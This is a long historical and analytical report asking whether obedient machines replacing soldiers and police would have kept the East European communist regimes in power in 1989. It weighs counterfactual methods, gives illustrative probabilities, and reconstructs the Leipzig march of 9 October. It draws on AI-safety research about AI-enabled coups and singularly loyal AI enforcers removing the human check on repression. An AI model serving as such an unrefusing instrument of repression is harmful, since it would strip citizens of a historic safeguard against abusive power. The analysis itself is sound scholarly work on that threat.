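# Would automated enforcement have saved the communist regimes in 1989?

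## What fell in 1989, and what would automated enforcement have been?

Between June and December 1989 the communist parties of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania lost the monopoly on power they had held since the late 1940s. All six countries belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. By the end of 1990 each had held a competitive national election, and East Germany had ceased to exist. Very few people died in the change outside Romania.

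These governments had large police forces and armies, but in several of the six countries those forces did not suppress the crowds. One common explanation is that the armed men were unwilling to fire on fellow citizens. If so, the regimes might have survived with automated enforcement, meaning policing and armed repression by machines that obey whoever commands them, with no human at the point of action who could refuse. Such machines would replace enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police officers, militiamen and border guards who carry out a regime's orders to use force. Enforcer refusal covers open disobedience, quiet evasion and changing sides.

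Roberts (1991), in *Civil Resistance in the East European and Soviet Revolutions*, wrote that the events could be read as confirming an old proposition that all government, even totalitarian government, rests on the cooperation of the ruled and collapses when they withdraw it. Roberts also thought this reading too simple, because it ignores the circumstances, including military ones, in which the crowds succeeded. Automated enforcement would make the cooperation of human enforcers unnecessary, but the government would still need the cooperation of everybody else.

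### The forces behind the party

Authority in a communist state ran down from the Politburo, the small committee of senior officials who led the ruling party. In East Germany that party was the Socialist Unity Party, or SED. Generals, ministers and police chiefs were party members, and the party kept political officers in the army to monitor its loyalty.

The secret police recruited informers, kept files and arrested opponents. East Germany's was the Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi. The regular police kept order in the streets and had riot units for use against demonstrations. The army consisted largely of conscripts trained for a war with the West and hardly at all for handling crowds. Several ruling parties also commanded their own militias, which were part-time armed units of factory workers. The SED set up its militia, the Kampfgruppen ("combat groups"), after a workers'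 uprising in June 1953.

The Soviet army backed all of these, with garrisons in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, though not in Bulgaria or Romania. Soviet troops put down the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956, and in 1968 they led an invasion of Czechoslovakia to stop reforms that the country's own communist party had begun. Afterwards the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev claimed a right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger, which became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. The rulers of Eastern Europe took this as a guarantee that Soviet troops would rescue them from their own populations, but by the autumn of 1989 they could no longer count on it.

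These forces differed in how close their members were to the people they might have to fight. A conscript could have a cousin in the crowd, and a militiaman a co-worker, but a Soviet soldier had no relatives there. For a party leader who doubted his own men, Soviet troops were the closest available option to enforcers without local ties, but Moscow decided whether to send them.

### The sequence of events

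The changes began in Poland. Candidates of Solidarity, the independent trade union that the government had suppressed under martial law in 1981, decisively beat the communists in the parliamentary election of 4 June. On 12 September parliament endorsed a coalition government led by Solidarity's Tadeusz Mazowiecki.

In Hungary the ruling party accepted the principle of free elections in June and agreed terms with the opposition on 18 September. The government had meanwhile begun dismantling the fence on the Austrian border, and in September it let East German refugees cross into Austria.

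In East Germany, at least 50,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October without the violence that many had expected. Erich Honecker, the party leader, resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

A day later, senior colleagues in Bulgaria removed Todor Zhivkov, who had led the party for 35 years. His successor, Petar Mladenov, announced in December that the party would give up its monopoly on power.

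In Czechoslovakia, riot police beat student demonstrators in Prague on 17 November. Much larger demonstrations followed, then a general strike on 27 November. On 29 December, parliament elected the dissident playwright Václav Havel president.

Romania's regime was the last to fall, and its fall was the bloodiest. Security forces fired on demonstrators in the city of Timișoara from 17 December. The army changed sides on 22 December as Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on 25 December.

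The six regimes fell in different ways. Roberts found no dramatic confrontation or sudden transfer of power in Hungary, where ideas inside the party had been shifting for years. He attributed the Polish outcome partly to party leaders who had slowly recognised that their system was bankrupt. He saw East Germany as a much clearer case of peaceful public pressure forcing a reluctant regime to change. An argument about reluctant enforcers applies more strongly where a regime and a crowd actually faced each other.

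### The argument from reluctant soldiers

This report tests the claim that the communist governments would have kept power in 1989 if they had commanded machines that always obeyed. Researchers have made a general argument about AI and political power, and this claim applies it to the past.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the administration and workers to keep the economy going. This spreads power through society, because any of these people may refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI would remove the dependence by letting a ruler replace them with systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning loyal to one person or a small group. The ruler would not have to earn and keep that loyalty, as with human staff, because it would be built in. Davidson and colleagues call human reluctance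 to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and they conclude that without it a head of state or senior officer could stage a coup much more easily.

Most of their evidence concerns coups. They point to soldiers who refused to take part, and note that a plotter would not have to automate a whole army. By their account, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops were enough in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Forces this small can succeed when the rest of the army stands aside. These numbers are a poor guide to 1989, because a coup is directed at a few people in a few buildings, while more than 300,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig alone on 30 October. Clearing or deterring crowds of that size in several cities at once would have required a great many machines.

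*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) comes closer to the events of 1989. It is about the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI takes over the work that people do in them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus, and they think this ties a government to its population in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population from which it draws its forces, those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as organisations or as individuals. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both ties, and add that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government.

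Forces can "let others do so" by staying in their barracks while a crowd takes over the streets. An army that does this withdraws the support on which the government relied, even though it has not staged a coup and may not have disobeyed any order. Machines under the government's command would prevent this as well as open mutiny.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has brought the same idea to a wider public. In a January 2026 essay that Magee quotes, he writes that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

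Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Kulveit and colleagues mention 1989 or the fall of European communism. This is surprising, because 1989 looks like the best modern illustration of what they describe. It also leaves open whether their argument fits the history. If enforcers' refusal to obey turns out to explain little of what happened, the argument loses its most obvious historical support. It could still be right about the future, because it concerns what rulers will be able to do with machines that nobody had in 1989.

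The general argument differs from the 1989 case in two ways that affect how far it applies. Davidson and colleagues write mainly about people who seize power, although they say that an autocrat could use some of the same methods to consolidate his rule. The communist leaders already held power and wanted to keep it. Davidson and colleagues also have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and that could replace workers as well as soldiers. In April 2025 they judged such AI to be far beyond the systems of the day. The 1989 hypothetical requires only machines that can do on command what a riot policeman or a rifleman does.

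Among possible rules for military AI, Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a strict ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. The human army would have sole responsibility for responding to a domestic insurrection, so the rule would keep in place the soldiers whom automated enforcement would replace.

### Three versions of the machine

"Automated enforcement" could mean quite different kinds of equipment, and the answer for 1989 may depend on which kind a regime had. In all three versions considered here, the machines work reliably and obey the party leadership in office.

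In the most limited version, machines only watch and identify people. They recognise faces in a crowd, record who met whom and show the police where to go, but an officer still has to make the arrest and can refuse. This is not strictly automated enforcement, but it belongs in the comparison because Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that a government that knows enough in advance can stop a crowd from forming. In East Germany, such machines would have extended the work the Stasi already did with informers and paper files.

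A more capable version can also disperse crowds. Its machines block streets, use gas or water, and seize people, but they are not meant to kill. They would have replaced the riot police in Leipzig or Prague.

In the most extreme version, lethal machines would have taken the place of soldiers with rifles, firing when the commander ordered and at whomever the commander designated.

More lethal machines would not necessarily have been more useful to a frightened Politburo, because somebody at the top would still have had to order the use of any machine. A leader unwilling to order a massacre might have ordered machines to clear a square, particularly if he expected few deaths. Machines that disperse crowds could therefore have made a difference in countries whose leaders would not have used machines that kill.

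States were using AI to watch and identify people in late 2026. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems that states have deployed, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Russia's Sfera and British police vans with live facial recognition. Weapons that can replace soldiers also exist, at least for war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reported that machine learning already allowed weapons to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. In 2026 Anthropic refused a reported Pentagon demand to lift its ban on using its AI in fully autonomous weapons, according to *Should AI be able to give a kill order* (2026), in the technology magazine Stuff. Crowd control appears to be less automated. Police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones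 to drop tear gas on protesting farmers in 2024, but human operators flew them.

### What would count as saved

A regime can lose its leader and survive. The SED replaced Honecker with Egon Krenz, and the Bulgarian party replaced Zhivkov with Mladenov, hoping to keep control. Roberts suggests that if Moscow had any plan for Eastern Europe in 1989, it was a managed handover to communist reformers of this kind. "Saved" must therefore refer to the ruling party and its monopoly on power, whoever led it.

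On 1 January 1990 Hungary, East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia all still had prime ministers who had risen through the ruling party, even though one-party rule was over or ending in each, so who held office is not enough to show whether a regime had survived. Roberts describes the revolutions as all ending in either an open transfer of power or a public admission that the one-party system had to go. A regime counts as saved here if neither had happened by the date in question, so that the party still governed and had not agreed to let voters remove it. By that standard, all six regimes had fallen by 1 January 1990.

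That day is the first of two test dates. It tests whether machines would have kept a regime in power through the autumn, when the crowds were largest and each government could watch its neighbours give way. The second date is 1 January 1995, because force might have cleared the streets in October 1989 but left a government just as unpopular and just as short of hard currency, the Western money it needed to buy imports and service its loans. The later date also falls three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, so a regime that lasted until then would have had to outlive the power that installed it.

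Election victories by former communists do not count as survival at either date. Successor parties returned to government in Poland in 1993 and in Hungary in 1994, but voters had elected them and could remove them.

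## How can a claim about 1989 be tested when several causes may each have been enough?

The claim that obedient machines would have saved the communist governments is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the past had been different. Many historians distrust such claims, and A. J. P. Taylor held that historians should never speculate about what did not happen. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that anyone who explains a single event relies on a counterfactual. Saying that reluctant soldiers brought down the East German regime implies that it would probably have lasted longer with willing ones.

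Fearon argues on statistical grounds that a researcher cannot tell from a single event which of several possible causes mattered, because there are more explanations than cases. The researcher must add cases, either by finding other real events in which the suspected cause was absent or by imagining the same event without it. An imagined case provides no observed frequencies, so its support must come from known facts about the period and from general principles that have evidence of their own, such as the principle that plotters do not act unless they expect enough backing.

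Fearon advises researchers to state explicitly what else might have happened, and mentions the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe as an event that needs this treatment. In this report, the alternative is a regime that counts as saved on one of the two test dates, 1 January 1990 or 1 January 1995. Fearon also advises changing as little of the actual past as possible. In their edited volume *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones, because political scientists had no agreed standards. The volume includes a chapter by George Breslauer on the use of counterfactuals in Western studies of Soviet politics and foreign relations.

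Comparing the six countries with one another helps only to a limited extent, because several of the proposed causes were present together in most of them. A researcher can list five conditions and show that all five were present wherever the outcome occurred, yet still not know whether one of them alone caused it. Fearon calls this the "loading up" of explanatory factors. The most useful real cases are those in which some of the conditions were present without the others. Leaders in Romania and China ordered their forces to fire in 1989, and the Polish government imposed martial law in 1981, when Soviet policy was still to keep communist parties in power.

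### Two ways for a regime to fall

Whether removing one cause would have changed the outcome depends on how the causes combined. Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005) starts with the simplest case, the necessary condition. Calling a factor necessary for a collapse means that the collapse would not have happened without it, so the causal claim and the counterfactual are the same.

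This link breaks in cases of overdetermination, where several causes were present and each alone would have produced the outcome. If two bullets pass through a man's heart, he would still have died if either one had missed, but he would have lived if both had missed.

Suppose that a communist regime in 1989 could survive only if its leaders ordered the use of force, its enforcers obeyed, Moscow consented, and the government had enough money to carry on afterwards. In this *single-failure structure*, any one missing condition brings the regime down, so machines that always obey save it only if disobedience was its sole problem. A government that lacked both obedient soldiers and Soviet consent would have fallen even with the machines.

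In a *combination structure*, collapse required several factors together, and the absence of any one would have prevented it. Mark Kramer, a Harvard specialist on the Soviet bloc, describes such a combination in an interview with Schweitzer, *Gorbachev's go-ahead* (Schweitzer and Kramer, 2009). Mikhail Gorbachev was committed to reform and to avoiding violence in Eastern Europe, millions of people were willing to demonstrate, and hardline leaders lost heart once they realised that Moscow would not rescue them. Kramer considers none of these factors sufficient alone. Without the Soviet change, he argues, Soviet troops would have intervened however many people wanted a different government. But the East German leaders had no intention of reforming, so crowds were also needed to make them back down. In *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, Kramer likewise calls the Soviet change a prerequisite but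 "hardly sufficient".

If it took all three of Kramer's factors together to bring down the regimes, removing any one would have been enough to save them. Enforcers' refusal to obey orders is not one of the three, so machines would have helped only by keeping people at home or restoring the leaders' nerve. Kramer attributes the loss of nerve to the loss of Soviet help, and it is not obvious that a reliable police force would have made up for that.

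Many causes fit neither simple pattern. Goertz and Levy mention what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS cause, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. A typical example is a short circuit that burns down a house. It could do so only with something flammable nearby and nobody there to put out the flames. Together these were enough, and without the short circuit the other conditions would not have burned the house down, though a fire could have started in some other way. Enforcer refusal could have been an INUS cause in one country and irrelevant in another.

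Goertz and Levy also point out that an event can have necessary conditions even if some links in the causal chain leading to it have several causes, each sufficient on its own. This may best describe several countries in 1989. Suppose that collapse required crowds that met little or no force. Leaders could decline to order force, or enforcers could decline to carry out the order, and automated enforcement would have prevented only the second.

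To weigh one cause against another, Fearon requires at least two imagined cases. Here they are a regime with perfectly obedient machines and no Soviet backing, and a regime with full Soviet backing and the human enforcers it actually had. Kramer firmly believes that in the second case Moscow could easily have stopped the process, that Poland's General Jaruzelski would have used force with Soviet approval, and that the East German leaders would have cracked down early with Moscow's support. If he is right, the loss of Soviet backing mattered a great deal even with human enforcers. The first case, machines without Soviet backing, needs separate evidence.

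### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the single-failure structure easier to follow. The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and they describe no particular country. Let the chance that leaders order force be 0.3, the chance that Moscow consents 0.2, the chance that there is enough money 0.5, and the chance that enforcers obey 0.6. Assume for now that the four are independent. The regime survives only if all four conditions hold, so the chances multiply:

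0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.018

Obedient machines would raise the chance that the order is obeyed from 0.6 to 1, which raises the chance of survival to 0.03. Leaders might also be more willing to give the order if they didn't have to fear a mutiny. If certain obedience doubles the chance of an order from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of survival rises to 0.06.

The money condition matters less over a few months than over five years. The historian Timothy Garton Ash argued in The New York Review of Books in November 2009 that states can live with large debts for a long time and do not simply go bankrupt. The example therefore leaves money out for the earlier test date.

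| Illustrative case | Chance of surviving to 1 January 1990 (money left out) | Chance of surviving to 1 January 1995 (money included) |
|---|---|---|
| Human enforcers | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Machines that always obey | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Machines that also double the chance of an order | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Out of 1,000 imagined regimes with the longer-term odds, 18 survive with human enforcers and 982 fall. Obedient machines save 12 of the 982, or 42 if they also embolden the leaders. Both numbers are small, even though machines raise the survival rate by two-thirds in the first case and more than triple it in the second.

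Even with certain obedience, the other three conditions limit the chance of survival to 0.03. If the chance of soldiers obeying had been only 0.1, machines would have raised the chance of survival tenfold, but only from 0.003 to the same 0.03. Certain Soviet consent, with human enforcers and everything else unchanged, would have raised the chance of survival from 0.018 to 0.09, three times the chance with certain obedience. This ranking depends on the numbers chosen, because making a condition certain helps most when that condition was least likely.

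The result is very different if a regime fell only when all four conditions failed together. With the same four probabilities, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.112. Most regimes would then survive without obedient machines, and the machines would save all the rest.

The fall of all six governments is some evidence against this second version. If their fates were independent, the chance of six collapses would be about two in a million under this version, compared with about 90 percent under the single-failure structure. This comparison overstates the evidence for the single-failure structure because the six fates were linked. The governments shared a patron, so one change in Moscow could affect all of them at once, and a collapse in one country could encourage crowds in the next.

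The choice of conditions can matter more than the numbers assigned to them. Suppose Soviet consent is dropped from the list for the short horizon, on the view that a determined government could have acted without it. The probability of survival is then 0.18 with human enforcers, 0.3 with obedient machines, and 0.6 with machines that also embolden the leaders. The argument that automated enforcement would have saved the regimes therefore depends heavily on whether Moscow's disapproval prevented the use of force.

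### When the conditions depend on one another

Multiplying the chances assumes that the conditions are independent, so that knowing whether one held would not change our estimate of the others. Kramer's account gives good reason to doubt this. He says that hardline leaders lost heart because Moscow withheld its backing, and that Jaruzelski and the East Germans would have used force if they had had that backing. An order to use force was therefore much more likely if Moscow consented.

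The example can include this link without changing the overall odds of either condition. If the chance of an order is 0.9 when Moscow consents and 0.15 when it does not, it is still 0.3 overall. The chance of survival to 1995 then rises from 0.018 to 0.054 with human enforcers, and from 0.03 to 0.09 with obedient machines, because favourable conditions now tend to occur together and more regimes have all of them.

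Money probably depended on Moscow too. Garton Ash writes that East Germany could have continued as a satellite for many years, in debt and crisis, as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to bear the burden. If the chance of enough money is 0.9 with Soviet consent and 0.4 without it, the average is still 0.5, but the chance of survival rises again, to about 0.10 with human enforcers and 0.16 with machines.

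Obedience may have depended on the other three conditions. A conscript has more reason to obey a confident government with Soviet support than one that looks likely to fall soon. If human enforcers would have obeyed nine times out of ten when those conditions held, the probability of survival without machines would already be about 0.15, and machines would raise it by less than two percentage points. Replacing soldiers who waver only when their government is failing for other reasons does little to save it.

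Dependence can also increase the machines' estimated effect. The doubled chance of an order is one example, since it assumes that leaders held back partly because they doubted their men would obey. If that doubt was the main reason for their restraint, the chance of an order once obedience is certain should be higher than 0.6. Evidence about what leaders believed their forces would do therefore matters as much as evidence about what those forces would have done.

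### Could such machines have existed in the world of 1989?

A counterfactual must also be cotenable, meaning that the imagined change is compatible with everything else the researcher holds fixed. Fearon takes this requirement from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

One can object that a Soviet bloc able to build machines that replace riot police and riflemen would have had a far stronger electronics industry, more to export and less need to borrow than the real bloc had in 1989. It might not have had Gorbachev's reforms either. Goertz and Levy summarise the view of Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth that economic and technological weakness almost inevitably pushed Soviet leaders to change their foreign policy. On that view, a bloc with advanced robots might never have faced the crisis of 1989.

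Part of this objection is easy to answer. Jon Elster, a philosopher and social scientist, argued that a counterfactual is illegitimate if a good theory implies that its starting point could not have happened. Fearon disagrees, because whether something had to occur has no direct bearing on what it caused. So a critic who says that nobody could have built the machines must also show that having them would have required other changes that affect the outcome. The argument about the economy does show this, so it needs a further reply.

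Even if the machines had come from abroad, as the usual reply suggests, other conditions would have had to differ. Buying them from the West would have left the East European economies as they were, but it would have used up hard currency those governments could not spare. Western governments also restricted sales of advanced technology to the bloc. Soviet machines would not have required hard currency, but a Soviet Union able to make them would itself have had a different economy. And if Gorbachev had sent them in 1989, he would have been helping to suppress the crowds, so Soviet policy would have had to change too.

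In the version that avoids these difficulties, each ruling party receives a free stock of working machines from outside the bloc shortly before the autumn of 1989, and no foreign power can switch them off. This scenario is artificial and could not have happened, but it changes the obedience of the enforcers while leaving debts, Soviet policy and the previous forty years as they were. Late delivery helps because machines on the streets since 1980 would have changed Solidarity, the other opposition movements and perhaps the ruling parties.

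Cotenability concerns whatever must already have been different for the machines to be there. If the machines then make leaders bolder or keep crowds at home, those effects belong in the answer.

Fearon expects small changes, such as a single policy decision, to pass this test more easily than large ones. Replacing the force that stood ready in Leipzig on 9 October with automated enforcement is a smaller change than replacing every policeman and soldier in East Germany, and its immediate effects are easier to trace. But we would learn less about whether the regime would have survived, because after clearing one city it would still have faced protests in the others.

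### Knowing how it ended

Garton Ash warns that everyone who writes about 1989 must contend with hindsight bias, the tendency to see the actual outcome as more probable than alternatives that seemed real at the time. His example is a massacre in Central Europe like the one around Tiananmen Square in Beijing that June. He also recalls the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski's "law of the infinite cornucopia", according to which one can find endless explanations for any event.

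If we treat every plausible explanation as a sufficient cause once we know the result, any collapse will look overdetermined, with more causes than it needed. This may explain some of the appeal of the single-failure structure. A long list of weaknesses shows that a regime was in trouble, but each one needs its own argument that it was fatal, since many had existed for years while the regimes stayed in power.

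Expectations before the event were very different. Kramer knew nobody in the mid-1980s who predicted that communism in Eastern Europe would disintegrate by 1989. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, but he expected a war with China to destroy it. In 1975 the historian Adam Ulam concluded that a truly reformist Soviet leader could not deny Eastern Europe the same freedoms, but he did not believe such a leader would ever come to power. In April 1989 Kramer wrote an article that included the collapse of the whole bloc among its scenarios. He did not think it likely, but many readers still found the article too bold.

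People under these governments had reason to hide their opposition, and outsiders could not see how weak the regimes were, so the collapse could have surprised many people without being a matter of luck. Still, the failed forecasts show that informed people at the time thought the regimes could survive, so a claim that the collapse was inevitable needs more support than the fact that it happened.

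The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the outcome was known, including orders, police reports and records of what leaders expected. Later testimony is weaker. Levy notes that leaders use counterfactuals to defend their policies and to distance themselves from failures, and Kramer found that archival records contradict Gorbachev's later account of what he had told his allies in 1985. Some evidence from before the outcome exists for Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Garton Ash, drawing on the historian Mary Elise Sarotte, reports that the authorities mobilised 8,000 police, soldiers and Stasi men, and that hospitals were told to prepare beds for possible victims.

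## In East Germany, was it the troops or the leaders who held back?

On the evening of 9 October 1989, the security forces in Leipzig had orders to prevent a demonstration. About 70,000 people marched past them, and nobody fired. Obedient machines could have broken up the march if policemen and militiamen had refused to attack, but if their commanders had already called off the attack, they could have called off the machines too. Maubach, in *Unwahrscheinliches Glück* ("Improbable Luck"), reports that historians regard this evening as when the East German revolution turned towards non-violence, so the reason nobody fired in Leipzig matters for the whole country.

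### Force in the preceding week

The police had been beating demonstrators for a week. On 2 October up to 20,000 people marched in Leipzig and pushed through a police line, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989*. Farther along the route they met police equipped for the first time with helmets, shields, batons and dogs. The museum calls the police response the most brutal use of force in Leipzig up to then.

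On 3 October the government closed the border with Czechoslovakia to stop people leaving for the West. The next day about 20,000 people gathered at Dresden's main station, where a train carrying East German refugees from Prague to Bavaria was due to pass. Some rioted, and the police held them off with water. Maubach reports more than a thousand arrests. The political scientist Walter Süß (2004) gives 224 for 4 October in *Von der Ohnmacht des Volkes zur Resignation der Mächtigen* ("From the Powerlessness of the People to the Resignation of the Powerful"), so Maubach's total probably includes the following nights.

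East Germany celebrated its fortieth anniversary on 7 October with Gorbachev as guest of honour. That day and the next, security forces broke up demonstrations in East Berlin and other cities. They arrested thousands of people, many of them bystanders, according to *Keine Gewalt!* ("No Violence!"), a collection from the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, which keeps the Stasi's files. One witness described people raising their arms and calling "No violence" as the police line advanced on them.

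Two days before the Leipzig march, East German police were still carrying out orders to beat and arrest peaceful people. This is good evidence that they would have used batons against a crowd of similar size on 9 October, but much weaker evidence about the use of rifles, because none of these operations required anyone to shoot into a crowd.

### Leipzig on 9 October

In a 1999 newspaper article, *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* ("This Phenomenon Can No Longer Be Met by Police Means"), Hertle reconstructs the day with quotations from police and party records. Major General Gerhard Straßenburg, head of the district police, had drawn up a plan by 6 October, and Interior Minister Friedrich Dickel approved it. The police were to prevent any crowd from forming in the city. If a march formed anyway, they were to split it, break up or encircle the parts,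 and arrest the ringleaders.

About 8,000 men stood ready to do this. They came from the regular police, the interior ministry's reserves, the Stasi's combat units, the factory militia and the army, which supplied some companies but otherwise stayed in the background. The police commanders expected up to 50,000 demonstrators.

The orders from Berlin were severe. On the morning of 8 October, Honecker sent the regional party leaders a telex saying that he expected more "riots" and wanted them prevented from the outset (*Fernschreiben des Generalsekretärs Honecker an die SED-Bezirksleitungen*, in the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records). In a letter of the same day, also in the collection, Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, told his unit heads to prepare for harder confrontations. He put all his staff on full alert, told them to carry their service weapons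 at all times, and asked for reserves that could go on the offensive at short notice.

On 6 October the local party newspaper also warned the public, printing a letter in which a militia commander promised to stop "counter-revolutionary" actions, with weapons in hand if necessary. *9 October in Leipzig* describes the letter as written to order. Still, the steps in Straßenburg's plan were riot-control measures, and Hertle reports no order to fire on the marchers.

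The party also tried to fill the city centre with its own people. The writer Reinhard Bernhof later read a coded telex from the Leipzig party to Krenz and quotes it in *Leipziger Protokoll*. According to the telex, 5,000 members of the party, its youth organisation and the trade unions were to assemble at three in the afternoon, and 2,000 people were to fill the Nikolaikirche, one of the churches that held Monday prayers for peace.

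At five o'clock thousands of people attended prayers in four churches, and more kept arriving in the centre. Civil rights activists had prepared 30,000 leaflets asking demonstrators and security forces to refrain from violence. Street loudspeakers broadcast a separate appeal by six local figures: the conductor Kurt Masur, the theologian Peter Zimmermann, the cabaret performer Bernd-Lutz Lange, and three secretaries of the SED's district leadership, Kurt Meyer, Jochen Pommert and Roland Wötzel. According to a programme sheet from the Berlin cinema Arsenal (1990) for a documentary about that autumn, all six believed that socialism in East Germany was finished unless somebody took an extraordinary step to convince the police, militia, army and Stasi to keep the peace.

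Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin watched on a live television link, which had no sound that day. Tens of thousands of people seemed to them to appear from every direction within a quarter of an hour. Between 6.15 and 6.30 the crowd began to move along the ring road around the old city.

At 6.35 Straßenburg obtained Dickel's decision that the forces should protect themselves and not attack. The forces had practised the dispersal the day before and knew which way to push the crowd. But Colonel General Karl-Heinz Wagner, the ministry's chief of staff, said the ministry had to recognise that it could not force so many people off the road. Hertle concludes that the unexpected size of the crowd broke the will to stop it.

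Immediately afterwards, Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the SED in the district and chairman of its emergency command, ordered the forces to take no action unless somebody attacked them or the buildings they were guarding. He had phoned Krenz to ask whether to break up the march at the main station, as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

Later accounts disagree about how much of this was a local decision. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, Straßenburg suggested a retreat, Honecker could not be reached by telephone, and Hackenberg revoked the order on his own authority. Maubach tells much the same story and adds that Honecker was supposedly out with a visiting Chinese delegation. In Hertle's account, Interior Minister Dickel consented to the retreat, which makes it less of a local initiative. The accounts are compatible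 if the police and the party each consulted their own superiors in Berlin, and Dickel approved the retreat while the party leadership failed to answer in time.

The order to prevent a march was still in force at 6.30. If everyone in Leipzig had waited for Krenz, the forces at the station would have had to attack or disobey. Senior officials cancelled the operation before the men on the ring road had to choose.

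### Missing militiamen and doubtful policemen

The men might still have refused if the order to attack had come. The best figures are for the militia. According to Hertle, only one battalion turned out at full strength. Five companies had between 40.2 and 58.3 percent of their men, and the missing men had stayed at home or changed sides. Those who stayed at home are the clearest case of enforcers refusing orders in Leipzig, because they evaded the order to turn out before they saw the crowd.

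However, few men were absent. Such a company was called a *Hundertschaft*, or "hundred", and if each of the five had a nominal strength of 100, they were short roughly 210 to 300 men in total, less than 4 percent of the force assigned to the city. Full attendance would hardly have changed the odds against 70,000 marchers. The absences may have mattered more because they gave the commanders reason to wonder what the rest would do under pressure.

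The evidence about the regular police concerns their mood. On 10 October their political department reported that more of the men than ever thought police methods no longer worked against this phenomenon, a view from which Hertle took his title. The report dates from the day after the retreat, so it may reflect what the men had just watched. Even if they thought force was useless, they may still have used it when ordered.

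Some riot policemen apparently refused to beat people. The opposition paper telegraph (1989) reported in October that the fate of such men in Berlin and Leipzig was still unclear. It also repeated a claim, made at a meeting of a small party allied with the SED, that a court had convicted at least one whole company. If true, this would be a far more serious breakdown than the militia's absences, but the paper had no confirmation. Its report is evidence that refusals happened, but it doesn't show how common they were.

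The Stasi's leaders were slow to recognise the danger. At a meeting on 31 August, Mielke asked one of his district chiefs whether another 17 June, the workers' uprising of 1953, was about to break out. The man assured him that it wasn't. According to Süß, the district chiefs claimed one after another to have things under control, and the Leipzig chief was a rare exception who spoke of growing protest. By 21 September Colonel Wiegand, one of the most important officers for domestic repression, was telling colleagues that the Stasi could no longer easily eliminate the opposition and that repressive measures were impossible in the circumstances. He based this on the political situation and did not say whether Stasi men would obey.

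Süß does find that many Stasi officers were confused. They had learned to regard the Soviet party as the leading force in the communist world, and now the crowds were demanding the reforms that Gorbachev stood for. Officers could no longer easily classify the protesters as enemies of socialism.

The army was poorly suited to domestic use for other reasons. Klein (2009) argues that the constitution gave it a purely external task and prohibited any use at home, that East German law had no provision for a state of emergency, and that the leadership around Krenz knew the army could do little inside the country. The prohibition cannot have been as absolute in practice as Klein suggests, since army companies were among the 8,000 in Leipzig. His claim that the army could do little at home is more convincing, given how little training the conscripts had in handling crowds.

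East Germany had many more armed men than it sent to Leipzig. Süß counts about 400,000 full-time members of the army, interior ministry and Stasi, and somewhat more than 200,000 militiamen. The force in Leipzig on 9 October was a little over 1 percent of that total. Most of these people had no training for street fighting, and many had duties elsewhere, but Leipzig was short of men partly because of a decision about where to put them.

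### From the march to Honecker's removal

After 9 October the leadership began to order restraint in writing, so police who held their fire under those orders were obeying their leaders. Honecker's order 9/89 for Leipzig, dated 13 October, banned firearms at demonstrations and allowed the police to act only if demonstrators used violence. The head of the emergency command in the neighbouring district of Halle also banned firearms at demonstrations that year, according to the catalogue entry for Archivportal-D's *Befehl 2/89 des Vorsitzenden der Bezirkseinsatzleitung Halle* (1989).

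Honecker's order did not keep him in office. On 16 October Mielke sent a report on the mood of the population to Krenz alone, which Süß considers unusual. In an accompanying note, Mielke wrote that the situation was serious because the workers were now involved. The Politburo removed Honecker the next day, and his resignation became public on 18 October.

In his first speech as party leader, Krenz said that every problem in East German society had a political solution. Süß takes this to mean that the party would not try to end the crisis by open repression. On 4 November, four weeks after police had beaten demonstrators in East Berlin, a demonstration took place there that the authorities had approved in advance. The police had agreed with the organisers on how to keep it peaceful.

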